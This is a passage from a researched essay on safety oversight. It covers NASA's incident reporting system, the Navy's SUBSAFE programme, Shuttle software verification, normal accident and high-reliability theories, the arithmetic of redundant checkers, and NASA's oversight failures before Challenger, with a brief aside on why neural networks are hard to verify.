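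The NTSB borrows expertise from the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and the FAA, which usually send specialists to help it gather facts. Only the board's own staff and members write the analysis and decide the probable cause. They still have to know enough to notice when a manufacturer's engineers are steering them away from something.

### Reporting a mistake without losing a licence

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots. The same thing happened in the nuclear industry a few years later. Operators at Three Mile Island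 had not been told about a similar incident at the Davis-Besse plant.

The FAA wanted to collect reports of such near misses, but it realised that pilots wouldn't trust an agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* from AOPA, an association of private pilots. It therefore agreed to pay for a system run by NASA, which had no power over pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

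NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the bargain. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs attention, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. They may phone the reporter for more detail. They then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name, remove anything else that could identify the person, and destroy the original. The most useful reports go into a public database. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed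 to enlarge a painted X on pavement that pilots could mistake for part of the taxiway.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), so roughly one report in 280 leads to an alert. Processing a report costs only about $24, based on the figures in NASA's *Supporting Statement* of about $3 million a year for the processing contract and an expected 126,000 aviation reports. Airlines forward about 85 per cent of these reports from their own reporting schemes.

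Because people choose whether to report, the totals don't measure how common a problem is. A rise in reported near misses may only mean that more pilots have heard about the immunity. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent in 4,695 reports and mechanics 260, so NASA probably learns much more about mistakes in cockpits than in hangars. ASRS also has no authority to correct problems itself, and nobody can count the accidents it has prevented.

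### SUBSAFE

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) presented its best reconstruction to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.

Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those tested were substandard, which suggests the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. At least one probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked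 the pipes.

Operating procedures may have mattered too, and better pipe joints would not have corrected a bad one. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, testified that every aspect of the 1961 deep-dive procedure had been unsafe and that he had changed it, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to keeping water out of the submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers mark on diagrams which structures and components matter for SUBSAFE's purpose, and the strict rules apply only to those.

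For every job on a certified submarine system, the Navy requires what it calls objective quality evidence, such as a weld record, a pressure-test result or a signed assembly form. The Navy can't certify even a perfect weld without its record, because an inspector often can't judge a finished weld by looking at it. The Navy keeps these records for the submarine's whole life, and anyone who later opens up a certified system has to document how they restored it.

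Before a submarine goes to sea after construction or a major overhaul, SUBSAFE auditors examine a sample of the work and records. They also audit the organisations that do the work, including contractors, shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters. These organisational audits can reveal that a shipyard's procedures are getting sloppy even if its last submarine was fine.

Authority is split between three groups at headquarters:

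- Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, and for showing that the submarine meets the requirements.
- The technical authority, made up of senior engineers, sets the requirements and decides whether to allow an exception.
- The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone's compliance.

A programme manager who is six months behind schedule can't relax a welding standard, and the engineers who could relax it aren't responsible for the delivery date. When the submarine is ready, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two groups present. Any of the three can stop certification until somebody resolves the problem.

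### How much does the loss record prove?

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. From then until his testimony in 2003 it lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, compared with about thirteen at the earlier rate. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification.

That comparison favours SUBSAFE too much, because the early losses involved primitive boats. A fairer baseline is the period from the end of the Second World War to 1963, when the Navy lost three submarines (Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958 and Thresher in 1963). At that rate it would have lost about seven over the next forty years. If losses happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing one or none when seven are expected is about 1 per cent. But including Thresher biases the comparison, because its loss is the reason the count starts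 in 1963. Without Thresher, the expected number falls to between four and five, and the chance rises to about 6 per cent.

So luck is an unlikely but not absurd explanation. Showing that SUBSAFE made the difference is harder, because during the same years the Navy was also replacing diesel submarines with nuclear ones and improving its training and procedures. Britain's navy has not lost a submarine at sea since HMS Affray in 1951, twelve years before SUBSAFE began. Sullivan said that the evidence on Scorpion pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have addressed. That may be right, but if Scorpion is left out of the count for that reason, the baseline should also leave out earlier losses of that kind, such as Cochino's, which followed a battery fire.

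Individual incidents are better evidence. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface, which is what SUBSAFE is for. SUBSAFE's narrow scope also has drawbacks. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to USS Miami during an overhaul, and the Navy scrapped the submarine. The loss doesn't count against SUBSAFE's record because the program doesn't cover fire.

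A safety record can also look perfect while the programme is deteriorating. In the mid-1980s, when the Navy had never lost a certified submarine, it learned from audits and a run of component failures that people had become complacent and were starting to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. It had set up the safety and quality office as an independent organisation in 1985. Its annual employee training still includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

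### The Shuttle's software group

The Space Shuttle's main flight program controlled the engines, steering and landing. Four computers ran identical copies and compared results about 250 times a second, so that three could outvote one with a hardware fault. But a programming mistake would be in all four copies and could lead to a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. NASA therefore installed a fifth computer with backup software from a different contractor.

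The backup program also added risks. An outside checking firm found four potentially fatal errors in how the main and backup programs worked together, one of which could have shut down all the main engines, according to *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body.

The group that wrote the space shuttle's main program belonged to IBM, then Loral, then Lockheed Martin. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) reports that its programmers and verifiers had separate bosses. The programmers tried to deliver code with no errors for the verifiers to find, and the verifiers tried to embarrass them by finding some. The programmers began holding their own formal inspections to catch errors first, and the verifiers complained that this cut into their testing time. Together they found 85 per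 cent of errors before formal testing and 99.9 per cent before delivery to NASA.

They also worked from unusually detailed specifications, which ran to 40,000 pages. A change to let the Shuttle navigate by GPS involved 6,366 lines of code and needed 2,500 pages of specifications.

When somebody found an error, the group removed it, identified its root cause, corrected the part of the process that had let it through, and searched for similar errors elsewhere (National Research Council, *Statistical Software Engineering*, 1996). In one case, a rounding mistake stopped the Shuttle's robotic arm during a training simulation. The group found eight other places in the code with the same kind of calculation. Seven were harmless, but the eighth helped point the main antenna and could have cut off communication with the ground.

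Fishman reported 17 errors in the software's last eleven versions, though he called it "bug-free", and estimated that commercial programs of similar complexity would have 5,000. According to the 1993 review, 16 errors that could have destroyed a Shuttle or killed its crew had been reported in released versions since 1981. Eight of these were in code that flew, but the conditions that would have triggered them never arose in flight. Twelve less serious errors did show up in flight, and three of them threatened the mission.

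In May 1992, the crew of the Shuttle Endeavour was trying to reach a stranded satellite when a routine for calculating the shuttle's course failed to produce an answer. The routine compared numbers that the computer stored at different levels of precision. A good process had missed the problem because the code matched its specification and passed its tests, but the specification was wrong. Controllers on the ground found a workaround just before they would have had to abandon the rescue.

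Intermetrics, the outside firm that checked the software, might have caught the error. It had found more than 3,400 places where the program mixed levels of precision. But to save money, the Shuttle programme limited detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, and this routine wasn't counted among them. The 1993 review distinguished three kinds of independence. Intermetrics had technical independence, because it used its own people and tools. It had little managerial independence, because the Shuttle programme controlled what it examined, and little financial independence, because the programme paid it.

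NASA had added this outside check partly because of the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger accident, but by 1991 it planned to drop it. The check cost $3.2 million a year, out of about $100 million for all software development and checking. The National Research Council advised NASA to keep the check, and NASA did.

### Staff per thousand lines

In 1996 the group had about 260 people, a budget of $35 million and 420,000 lines of flight code. That is about 0.62 staff per thousand lines and $83 per line each year. At the same ratio, a program of ten million lines would need about 6,200 people.

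The ratio of staff to code depends heavily on what one counts. It falls to 0.15 if one includes the 1.4 million lines of code that the group also maintained for building and testing the flight program, and uses the National Research Council's slightly higher figure of 275 staff. But both ratios leave out NASA's own testers, the outside checkers and the programmers who wrote the backup software. The group was also updating a mature program, and writing one from scratch would take far more work per line.

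A trained neural network, the kind of system behind frontier AI, has no equivalent figure. Engineers could count staff per thousand lines of the code that trains and runs the network, but most of the network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which training sets automatically. Nobody specified what each weight should be, so a verifier has nothing to compare it with. Engineers also can't trace a fault to one weight and search for others with the same mistake, because a behaviour usually depends on many weights, each of which also affects many other behaviours.

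Counting staff per billion weights wouldn't help much either, because a small model that can make payments from a company's bank account may need more checking than a much larger one that recommends films. The FAA has nearly seventy years of experience in deciding how many engineers an aircraft needs, yet it lists neural networks among the technologies that create staffing challenges.

### Distance and power

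In all three systems, people who aren't responsible for the schedule check the work against detailed records. The systems differ in how separate the checkers are from the builders, and greater separation doesn't always give the checkers more power. The NTSB is a separate agency but can't ground aircraft. SUBSAFE's safety office belongs to the same naval command as the programme managers, yet it can keep a submarine in port. Intermetrics was a separate company, but the programme it was checking could tell it what to examine.

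The three fields also learn in different ways. Aviation has enough flights to learn a great deal from near misses, provided people report them and somebody acts. A joint team from government and industry also studies shared flight data for early signs of trouble. The Shuttle flew only 135 times in thirty years, and a submarine may never face the emergency that SUBSAFE prepares it for. With so few real tests, experience alone can't establish that a system is safe. Testing can't easily fill the gap, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that software fails less than once in ten million hours would take about 3,400 years of running it without a failure. The Navy and the Shuttle group relied instead on evidence about how people had done the work.

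## Does better organisation, or more oversight, prevent accidents?

The Navy's submarine programme and the Shuttle's software group suggest that careful organisation can make a dangerous technology fairly safe. Sociologists and engineers have disagreed since the 1980s about how much it can achieve. Normal accident theory holds that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Its critics point to high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than the systems' complexity would suggest. The evidence on both sides is weaker than its fame implies. Neither side says much about whether hiring more people to check a system makes it safer, a more practical question that simple arithmetic helps to answer.

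### Why Perrow thought some accidents were normal

Perrow wrote a paper for the Kemeny Commission and developed it into a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that two properties make a system prone to accidents that nobody can foresee.

A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or can't understand in time. In a chemical plant, for example, a leaking pipe might drip onto the cable of an instrument for a different process, giving operators a false reading with no obvious connection to the leak. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault at one station visibly holds up the next.

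Tight coupling means there is "no slack or buffer or give" between the parts (Perrow, quoted in *when accidents are normal*). A university can postpone a class by a week if the lecturer is ill, but a reactor core can't go a week without cooling water.

In a system with both properties, small failures can combine unexpectedly, and the effects spread before anybody works out what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident, meaning that such accidents come with the system's design, even if they are rare.

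Perrow also thought that interactive complexity and tight coupling require contradictory kinds of management. Interactive complexity requires decentralised control, because the people nearest the equipment have the best chance of diagnosing a strange fault and need freedom to investigate it. Tight coupling requires centralised control, because there is no time to experiment and everyone must carry out a drilled response at once. At Three Mile Island, the operators promptly followed their training when they should have been questioning their instruments. *Watching different countries and governments respond* (2020) describes Perrow's grid, which shows which kind of authority suits which system. The examples below come from Perrow's book.

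| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Most manufacturing: either style works | Dams: centralised |
| Complex interactions | Universities: decentralised | Nuclear plants: both at once |

Perrow thought that adding safeguards doesn't necessarily help, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

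Perrow's evidence has a circularity problem. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) reprints a footnote in which he conceded that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. Even if he did, his grid of industries by complexity and coupling predicts accident rates badly. He put aircraft in the most dangerous corner, although airliners very rarely crash, and mining outside it, although mining has killed a great many people. He could reply that most mining deaths have simple causes and that his theory concerns only accidents with complex ones, but then it covers only a small share of the accidents that regulators worry about.

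Perrow himself said in *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, published in The Montreal Review, that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because a normal accident happens when everyone is trying very hard to be safe. If he was right, better organisation could have prevented the two worst nuclear power disasters.

### What the fieldwork found

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. They and their colleagues spent long periods on two US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

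On an aircraft carrier, a very young crew launches and lands jets on a short, moving runway, and many of the crew leave every year. The ship normally runs on a strict naval hierarchy, but rank matters much less during flight operations, when even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. La Porte and Paula Consolini saw something similar among air traffic controllers. When traffic built up, colleagues gathered behind the busiest controller to watch for anything that person had missed, and supervisors kept out of the way. At Diablo Canyon, Paul Schulman found that departments had different ideas about how the plant might fail and had to persuade one another before changing a procedure.

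These observations suggest an answer to Perrow's dilemma. An organisation can be centralised most of the time and decentralised when it needs to be, provided it has trained its people thoroughly enough to make compatible decisions on their own.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations, later distilled the research into five principles:

- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff treat small errors as signs of bigger trouble. A sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent every aircraft in the air to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and commended the sailor the next day.
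- **Reluctance to simplify.** People distrust the first convenient explanation and listen to colleagues who see the problem differently.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** Managers know what is happening on the front line now, as well as what the plan says.
- **Commitment to resilience.** Everyone expects mistakes and practises containing them.
- **Deference to expertise.** In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

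The Berkeley group's account is plausible, but the group chose its cases because they had good safety records, so it is hard to know what produced those records. To show that preoccupation with failure prevents accidents, the researchers would also have had to look for it in similar organisations with bad records, which may have been just as preoccupied with failure.

It also isn't clear that all the organisations had good safety records. Roberts suggested counting how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but didn't, and calling it highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous business would pass this test, since one can imagine a disaster at every second of the day. They prefer to compare accident rates for a given activity, and note that the rate for aircraft carrier landings is relatively high.

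The carriers and control centres were also favourable cases. The researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little loss. If a sailor wrongly aborted a landing, the pilot could usually go round again with a delay of only a few minutes. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, because it keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Leveson and colleagues point out that this is rarely true of people working with new technology. So the fieldwork probably shows how to run a well-understood system carefully. It is much weaker evidence about systems that nobody fully understands, which were the ones that worried Perrow.

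### Bombers, a bear and the limits of safety

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied the organisations that controlled American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The optimists were most likely to be right about these organisations, which had disciplined staff, huge budgets, extensive backup systems and leaders who were desperate to avoid an accident. There had also never been an accidental nuclear explosion.

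Archives can help settle some disagreements between high-reliability theory and Perrow's theory. *High reliability organizations* (Little, 2019) reproduces Sagan's comparison of the two. High-reliability theorists expected backups to make a system safer and organisations to learn from their mistakes. Perrow's theory implied that backups would sometimes cause problems, and that people would learn poorly from mistakes because they were protecting their careers and departments.

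Sagan found many close calls that outsiders hadn't known about. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it, setting off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, one that meant war might have begun. Pilots were heading for take-off in fighters armed with nuclear missiles when an official drove onto the runway to stop them.

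In another case, the air force kept a B-52 bomber in the air near Thule, Greenland, as a backup for an early-warning radar. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the bomber's crew could say whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications line had merely failed. On 21 January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base, carrying four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the base, headquarters could have lost contact with the radar and its backup at the same moment, as it would have expected in a surprise attack.

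Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. Complex organisations tend to add safety devices with hidden common-mode (common-cause) failures, tight coupling lets trouble spread, and people's narrow interests limit what they learn afterwards. Sagan was in some ways gloomier than Perrow, because he thought strict military discipline could encourage loyal staff to hide mistakes. He didn't accuse anyone of incompetence. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his closing words, which say that the military had done better than anyone "should have reasonably expected".

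That concession leaves room for the optimists' view. As Leveson and colleagues observe, one reader can take Sagan's close calls as proof of luck, and another as proof that the safeguards worked. The official who stopped the fighters was part of the system. Sagan also searched for dangerous incidents and had no count of the days when nothing went wrong, so his cases can't give an accident rate. La Porte complained that his group had only described how some unusual organisations worked and had never promised that good organisation would prevent every accident. Still, if a perfect record can hide incidents like these, the record of an aircraft carrier or a power company deserves some suspicion too.

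### Leveson's alternative: safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. Chernobyl-type reactors had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

Her favourite example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. Investigators think the jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent sent a brief signal that the software registered as a landing, so it turned off the engines while the probe was still in the air. The legs and the software had both met their specifications. Backup legs or a second copy of the software wouldn't have helped, because the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

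Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. An engineer starts by listing the losses to avoid and the constraints that would prevent them, such as "the engines must stay on until the probe reaches the ground". Somebody or something must be responsible for enforcing each constraint, and must have the power to act, feedback about what is happening and an accurate picture of the system. Leveson applies the same analysis to people, companies, regulators and legislatures. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, often because the controller's picture of the system is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, believed that an open valve was closed.

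Dulac and colleagues apply the method to Walkerton, a small town in Ontario where contaminated drinking water made about 2,400 people ill in 2000 and killed seven. The province had closed a government laboratory that tested water, and towns had turned to private ones. Nobody required the private laboratories to tell the responsible ministries when they found bacteria. Walkerton's laboratory found contamination and told the town's utility, but the utility's manager kept quiet. There were enough tests and inspectors on paper, but the results didn't reach anyone who would act on them.

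Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow because she thinks he overlooked most of the remedies. He was right that backups add complexity, but engineers can also remove a hazard, use a less dangerous material, simplify the design or add slack. They can shape plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly. They can also prepare for accidents without predicting every cause, as they do when they put lifeboats on a ship.

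Leveson's theory is hard to refute, because after an accident an analyst can nearly always find some control that was inadequate. Most of the evidence for it consists of case studies by her and her colleagues. One of these used a simulation the team had built of NASA's plans to return to the Moon. In the simulation, pushing people to work faster made the design much less safe and improved the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because it caused so much rework. Nobody has shown with a good comparison group that organisations using Leveson's method have fewer accidents.

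Leveson's approach is nevertheless the most useful of the three for deciding what an overseer should do, because it requires somebody to name the constraint, the person responsible for it and the information that person needs, although the approach doesn't show how many people to hire.

### What a second checker is worth

Suppose a checker misses 10 per cent of the faults in a system. If a second checker is just as good, and misses faults independently of the first, the two together miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. Three such checkers miss 0.1 per cent. On these assumptions, a company could make its product as safe as it liked by hiring more checkers.

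The assumption of independence is usually wrong. Two checkers may have had the same training, read the same incomplete document or used the same faulty instrument. Engineers often handle this by splitting each checker's misses into an independent part and a part with a common cause, which every checker shares:

**P = βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ**

Here P is the proportion of faults that all the checkers miss, n is the number of checkers, q is the proportion that each one misses, and β (beta) is the share of each checker's misses that have a common cause. The first term gives the proportion that all the checkers miss for the same reason, and the second gives the proportion they all miss by coincidence. The formula is approximate, but close when misses are fairly rare.

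If q is 10 per cent and β is a fifth, common causes make all the checkers miss the same 2 per cent of faults. Each checker independently misses another 8 per cent. Two checkers together therefore miss 2 per cent plus 8 per cent of 8 per cent, or 2.64 per cent. The table gives the results for a system with 10,000 faults.

| Checkers | Faults missed if all misses are independent | Faults missed if a fifth of misses have a common cause |
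|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 264 |
| 3 | 10 | 205 |
| 4 | 1 | 200 |

The second checker is well worth having because they find 736 faults that the first missed. The third finds 59 more, and the fourth about five. The company would not find the remaining 200 by hiring more checkers.

Reducing the common causes helps much more than adding checkers. If β falls from a fifth to a tenth, two checkers miss 181 faults, whereas even a thousand checkers would miss more than that at the old value. In the 1980s a Lockheed L-1011 airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines after leaving Miami, because mechanics had fitted new plugs to every engine without the rubber rings that seal them. The crew managed to land. American rules for twin-engine airliners on long ocean routes now generally stop the same mechanic from doing the same job on both engines during one visit, which lowers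 β without adding mechanics.

The real value of β is hard to determine, and a fifth is only an illustration. Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, reported that engineers generally had trouble working out how much such failures affect backup systems. Checkers with nothing obvious in common can also miss the same faults, because some faults are difficult for everyone to catch. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

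### When more guards mean less security

Under the formula, each extra checker helps less than the one before, but never makes things worse. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that in real organisations an extra checker sometimes does make things worse. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging the United States to put more guards on its nuclear sites.

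The extra unit may itself cause a disaster. Sagan illustrates this with airliner engines in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. He assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures are violent enough to destroy the other engines too, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose that each engine has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a flight (far higher than the real rate) and that the aircraft can fly on any engine that still works. An aircraft with one engine would crash about 1.0 times per thousand flights, one with two engines 0.8 times, one with three 1.2 times and one with four 1.6 times. The second engine protects against failures of the first that leave the second intact. After that, each new engine mostly adds another chance of a violent failure. According to Sagan, Boeing used a calculation of this kind when it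 decided to give its 777 two engines.

A guard can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it, because one who is secretly working for terrorists has a gun and a key. Each new recruit slightly raises the chance of hiring such a person.

People may also do less when they know that others are doing the same job, which Sagan calls social shirking. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes two American fighter pilots who were each supposed to identify a pair of helicopters over Iraq in 1994. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had made the identification, and they shot down both helicopters, which were American, killing 26 people.

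Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks. Sagan's example of child-proof caps on aspirin bottles is doubtful. He cites research which found that the caps led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away, but a later study by Gregory Rodgers found that they had cut children's deaths from aspirin by about a third. A better example is the launch of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather might stop a rubber seal in the booster rocket from working. Senior managers at the company that made the booster at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal, even though the cold affected that one too. Other scholars put more weight on NASA's gradual acceptance of damaged seals, and the two explanations are compatible.

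### The case for adding checkers anyway

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, accepted that all these effects can occur but objected that Sagan had no data on how strong they were. His paper *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. The group does best with two guards, at 84 per cent, and is useless with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. The group then does best with five guards, at about 92 per cent, and declines only slowly after that. If the reduction is 5 per cent, the group soon reaches nearly 100 per cent and stays there for as many guards as Bunn plotted.

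More guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With a larger force, they might stay and fight. A larger force can also have two people present whenever one traitor could cause a catastrophe, as the military does when handling nuclear weapons. If there are three attackers, one traitor matters much less among twenty guards than among five.

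In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's argument on a computer. Infiltration by enemies made security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration worse. Greater risk-taking alone didn't make the system backfire. These results support Sagan less than they seem to, because Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the capacity to vet and supervise guards stayed the same however many the facility hired. A facility that hired supervisors along with guards might get a different result.

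Bunn suggested testing whether extra guards help by comparing how guard forces of different sizes perform in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. He wanted outsiders to design these exercises, since guards are unlikely to look hard for evidence of their own shirking. An organisation with other kinds of checkers could similarly plant known faults in a system and record which ones each checker misses. This would also give an estimate of β, at least for the kinds of faults people think to plant.

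Adding checkers does help if there are few to begin with and they are likely to miss different things. That means giving them different training, methods and information, and making sure that they don't all answer to the same boss. Each should also have to record a finding before seeing anyone else's, which makes it harder to rely on a colleague who hasn't looked. Even Perrow came round to a similar view, recommending in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999) that risky systems be broken into separate units with monitored links between them. Perrow also wanted outsiders to have a larger part in investigating accidents, so that a dense network of independent organisations would hold the operator to account.

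Organisations also have to fix the faults they find. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies Leveson's ideas to AI, argues that before many famous disasters people knew about the hazard and didn't act on it. The formula can show how much that matters. Two checkers of the kind described above find about 97 per cent of faults. If managers fix nine out of ten faults they hear about, 12.4 per cent of all faults remain. An unlimited number of checkers would reduce that only to 11.8 per cent. Keeping two checkers but fixing every fault they report would reduce it to 2.6 per cent.

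## Why have well-established oversight systems failed?

The Space Shuttle Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig all had official overseers, and before each disaster somebody had noticed signs of trouble. Inquiries found that NASA's safety staff depended on the managers whose work they checked, that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) didn't know how powerful a piece of Boeing's software had become, and that the offshore oil regulator had too few inspectors and barely trained them.

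### Challenger and the damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had to certify them before every flight. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center checked Thiokol's work, and managers at the Johnson Space Center and NASA headquarters then reviewed Marshall's. NASA also had its own safety and quality staff.

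Engineers had known about the weakness in the booster joint for more than eight years, according to the Rogers Commission report on the Challenger accident. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup seal, which meant a single failure could destroy the Shuttle, and then approved a waiver to keep flying. Much of the paperwork still listed the second O-ring as a backup five weeks after the accident.

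Hot gas eroded one of the O-rings sealing the Shuttle's booster joints on its second flight, in 1981, although nobody had expected gas to reach the rings. Thiokol, which made the boosters, later calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, so NASA accepted the damage, with a margin of about 5 per cent. From early 1984, more than half of all missions had damage in these joints. A likely cause was a safety check on the seals. NASA had raised the air pressure it used in the test, and the air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings.

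In April 1985, an O-ring in a different joint, on the shuttle booster's nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until somebody fixed the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The managers above Marshall did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

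On the evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that they recommended against launching with the joints below 53°F (12°C), the coldest on any earlier flight. An official at NASA's Marshall center said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately for thirty minutes. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then approved the launch. Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but this time had felt obliged to prove that it wasn't. Marshall's Shuttle projects manager told the head of Marshall about Thiokol's concerns but chose not to take them to the programme manager at Johnson, although his deputy had suggested it.

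The engineers' case against launching Challenger looked weaker than it was because the discussion covered only flights with damaged seals. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Challenger's joints were colder than on any of these flights, at about 31°F. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest earlier flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300.

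No safety representative was on the call, because nobody had thought to invite one. According to the Rogers Commission, only two of the chief engineer's 20 staff at headquarters worked on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. Safety offices at Marshall and at the launch site answered to the managers whose work they checked. Marshall's office had shrunk as flights became more frequent, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has recently lost staff while expecting more applications. A 1983 rule change had also ended Marshall's duty to report flight safety problems to the managers at Johnson. NASA had plenty of people who understood the seals, but its safety staff were not independent and the officials who could stop a launch did not have the information they needed.

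### Normalisation of deviance, and Columbia

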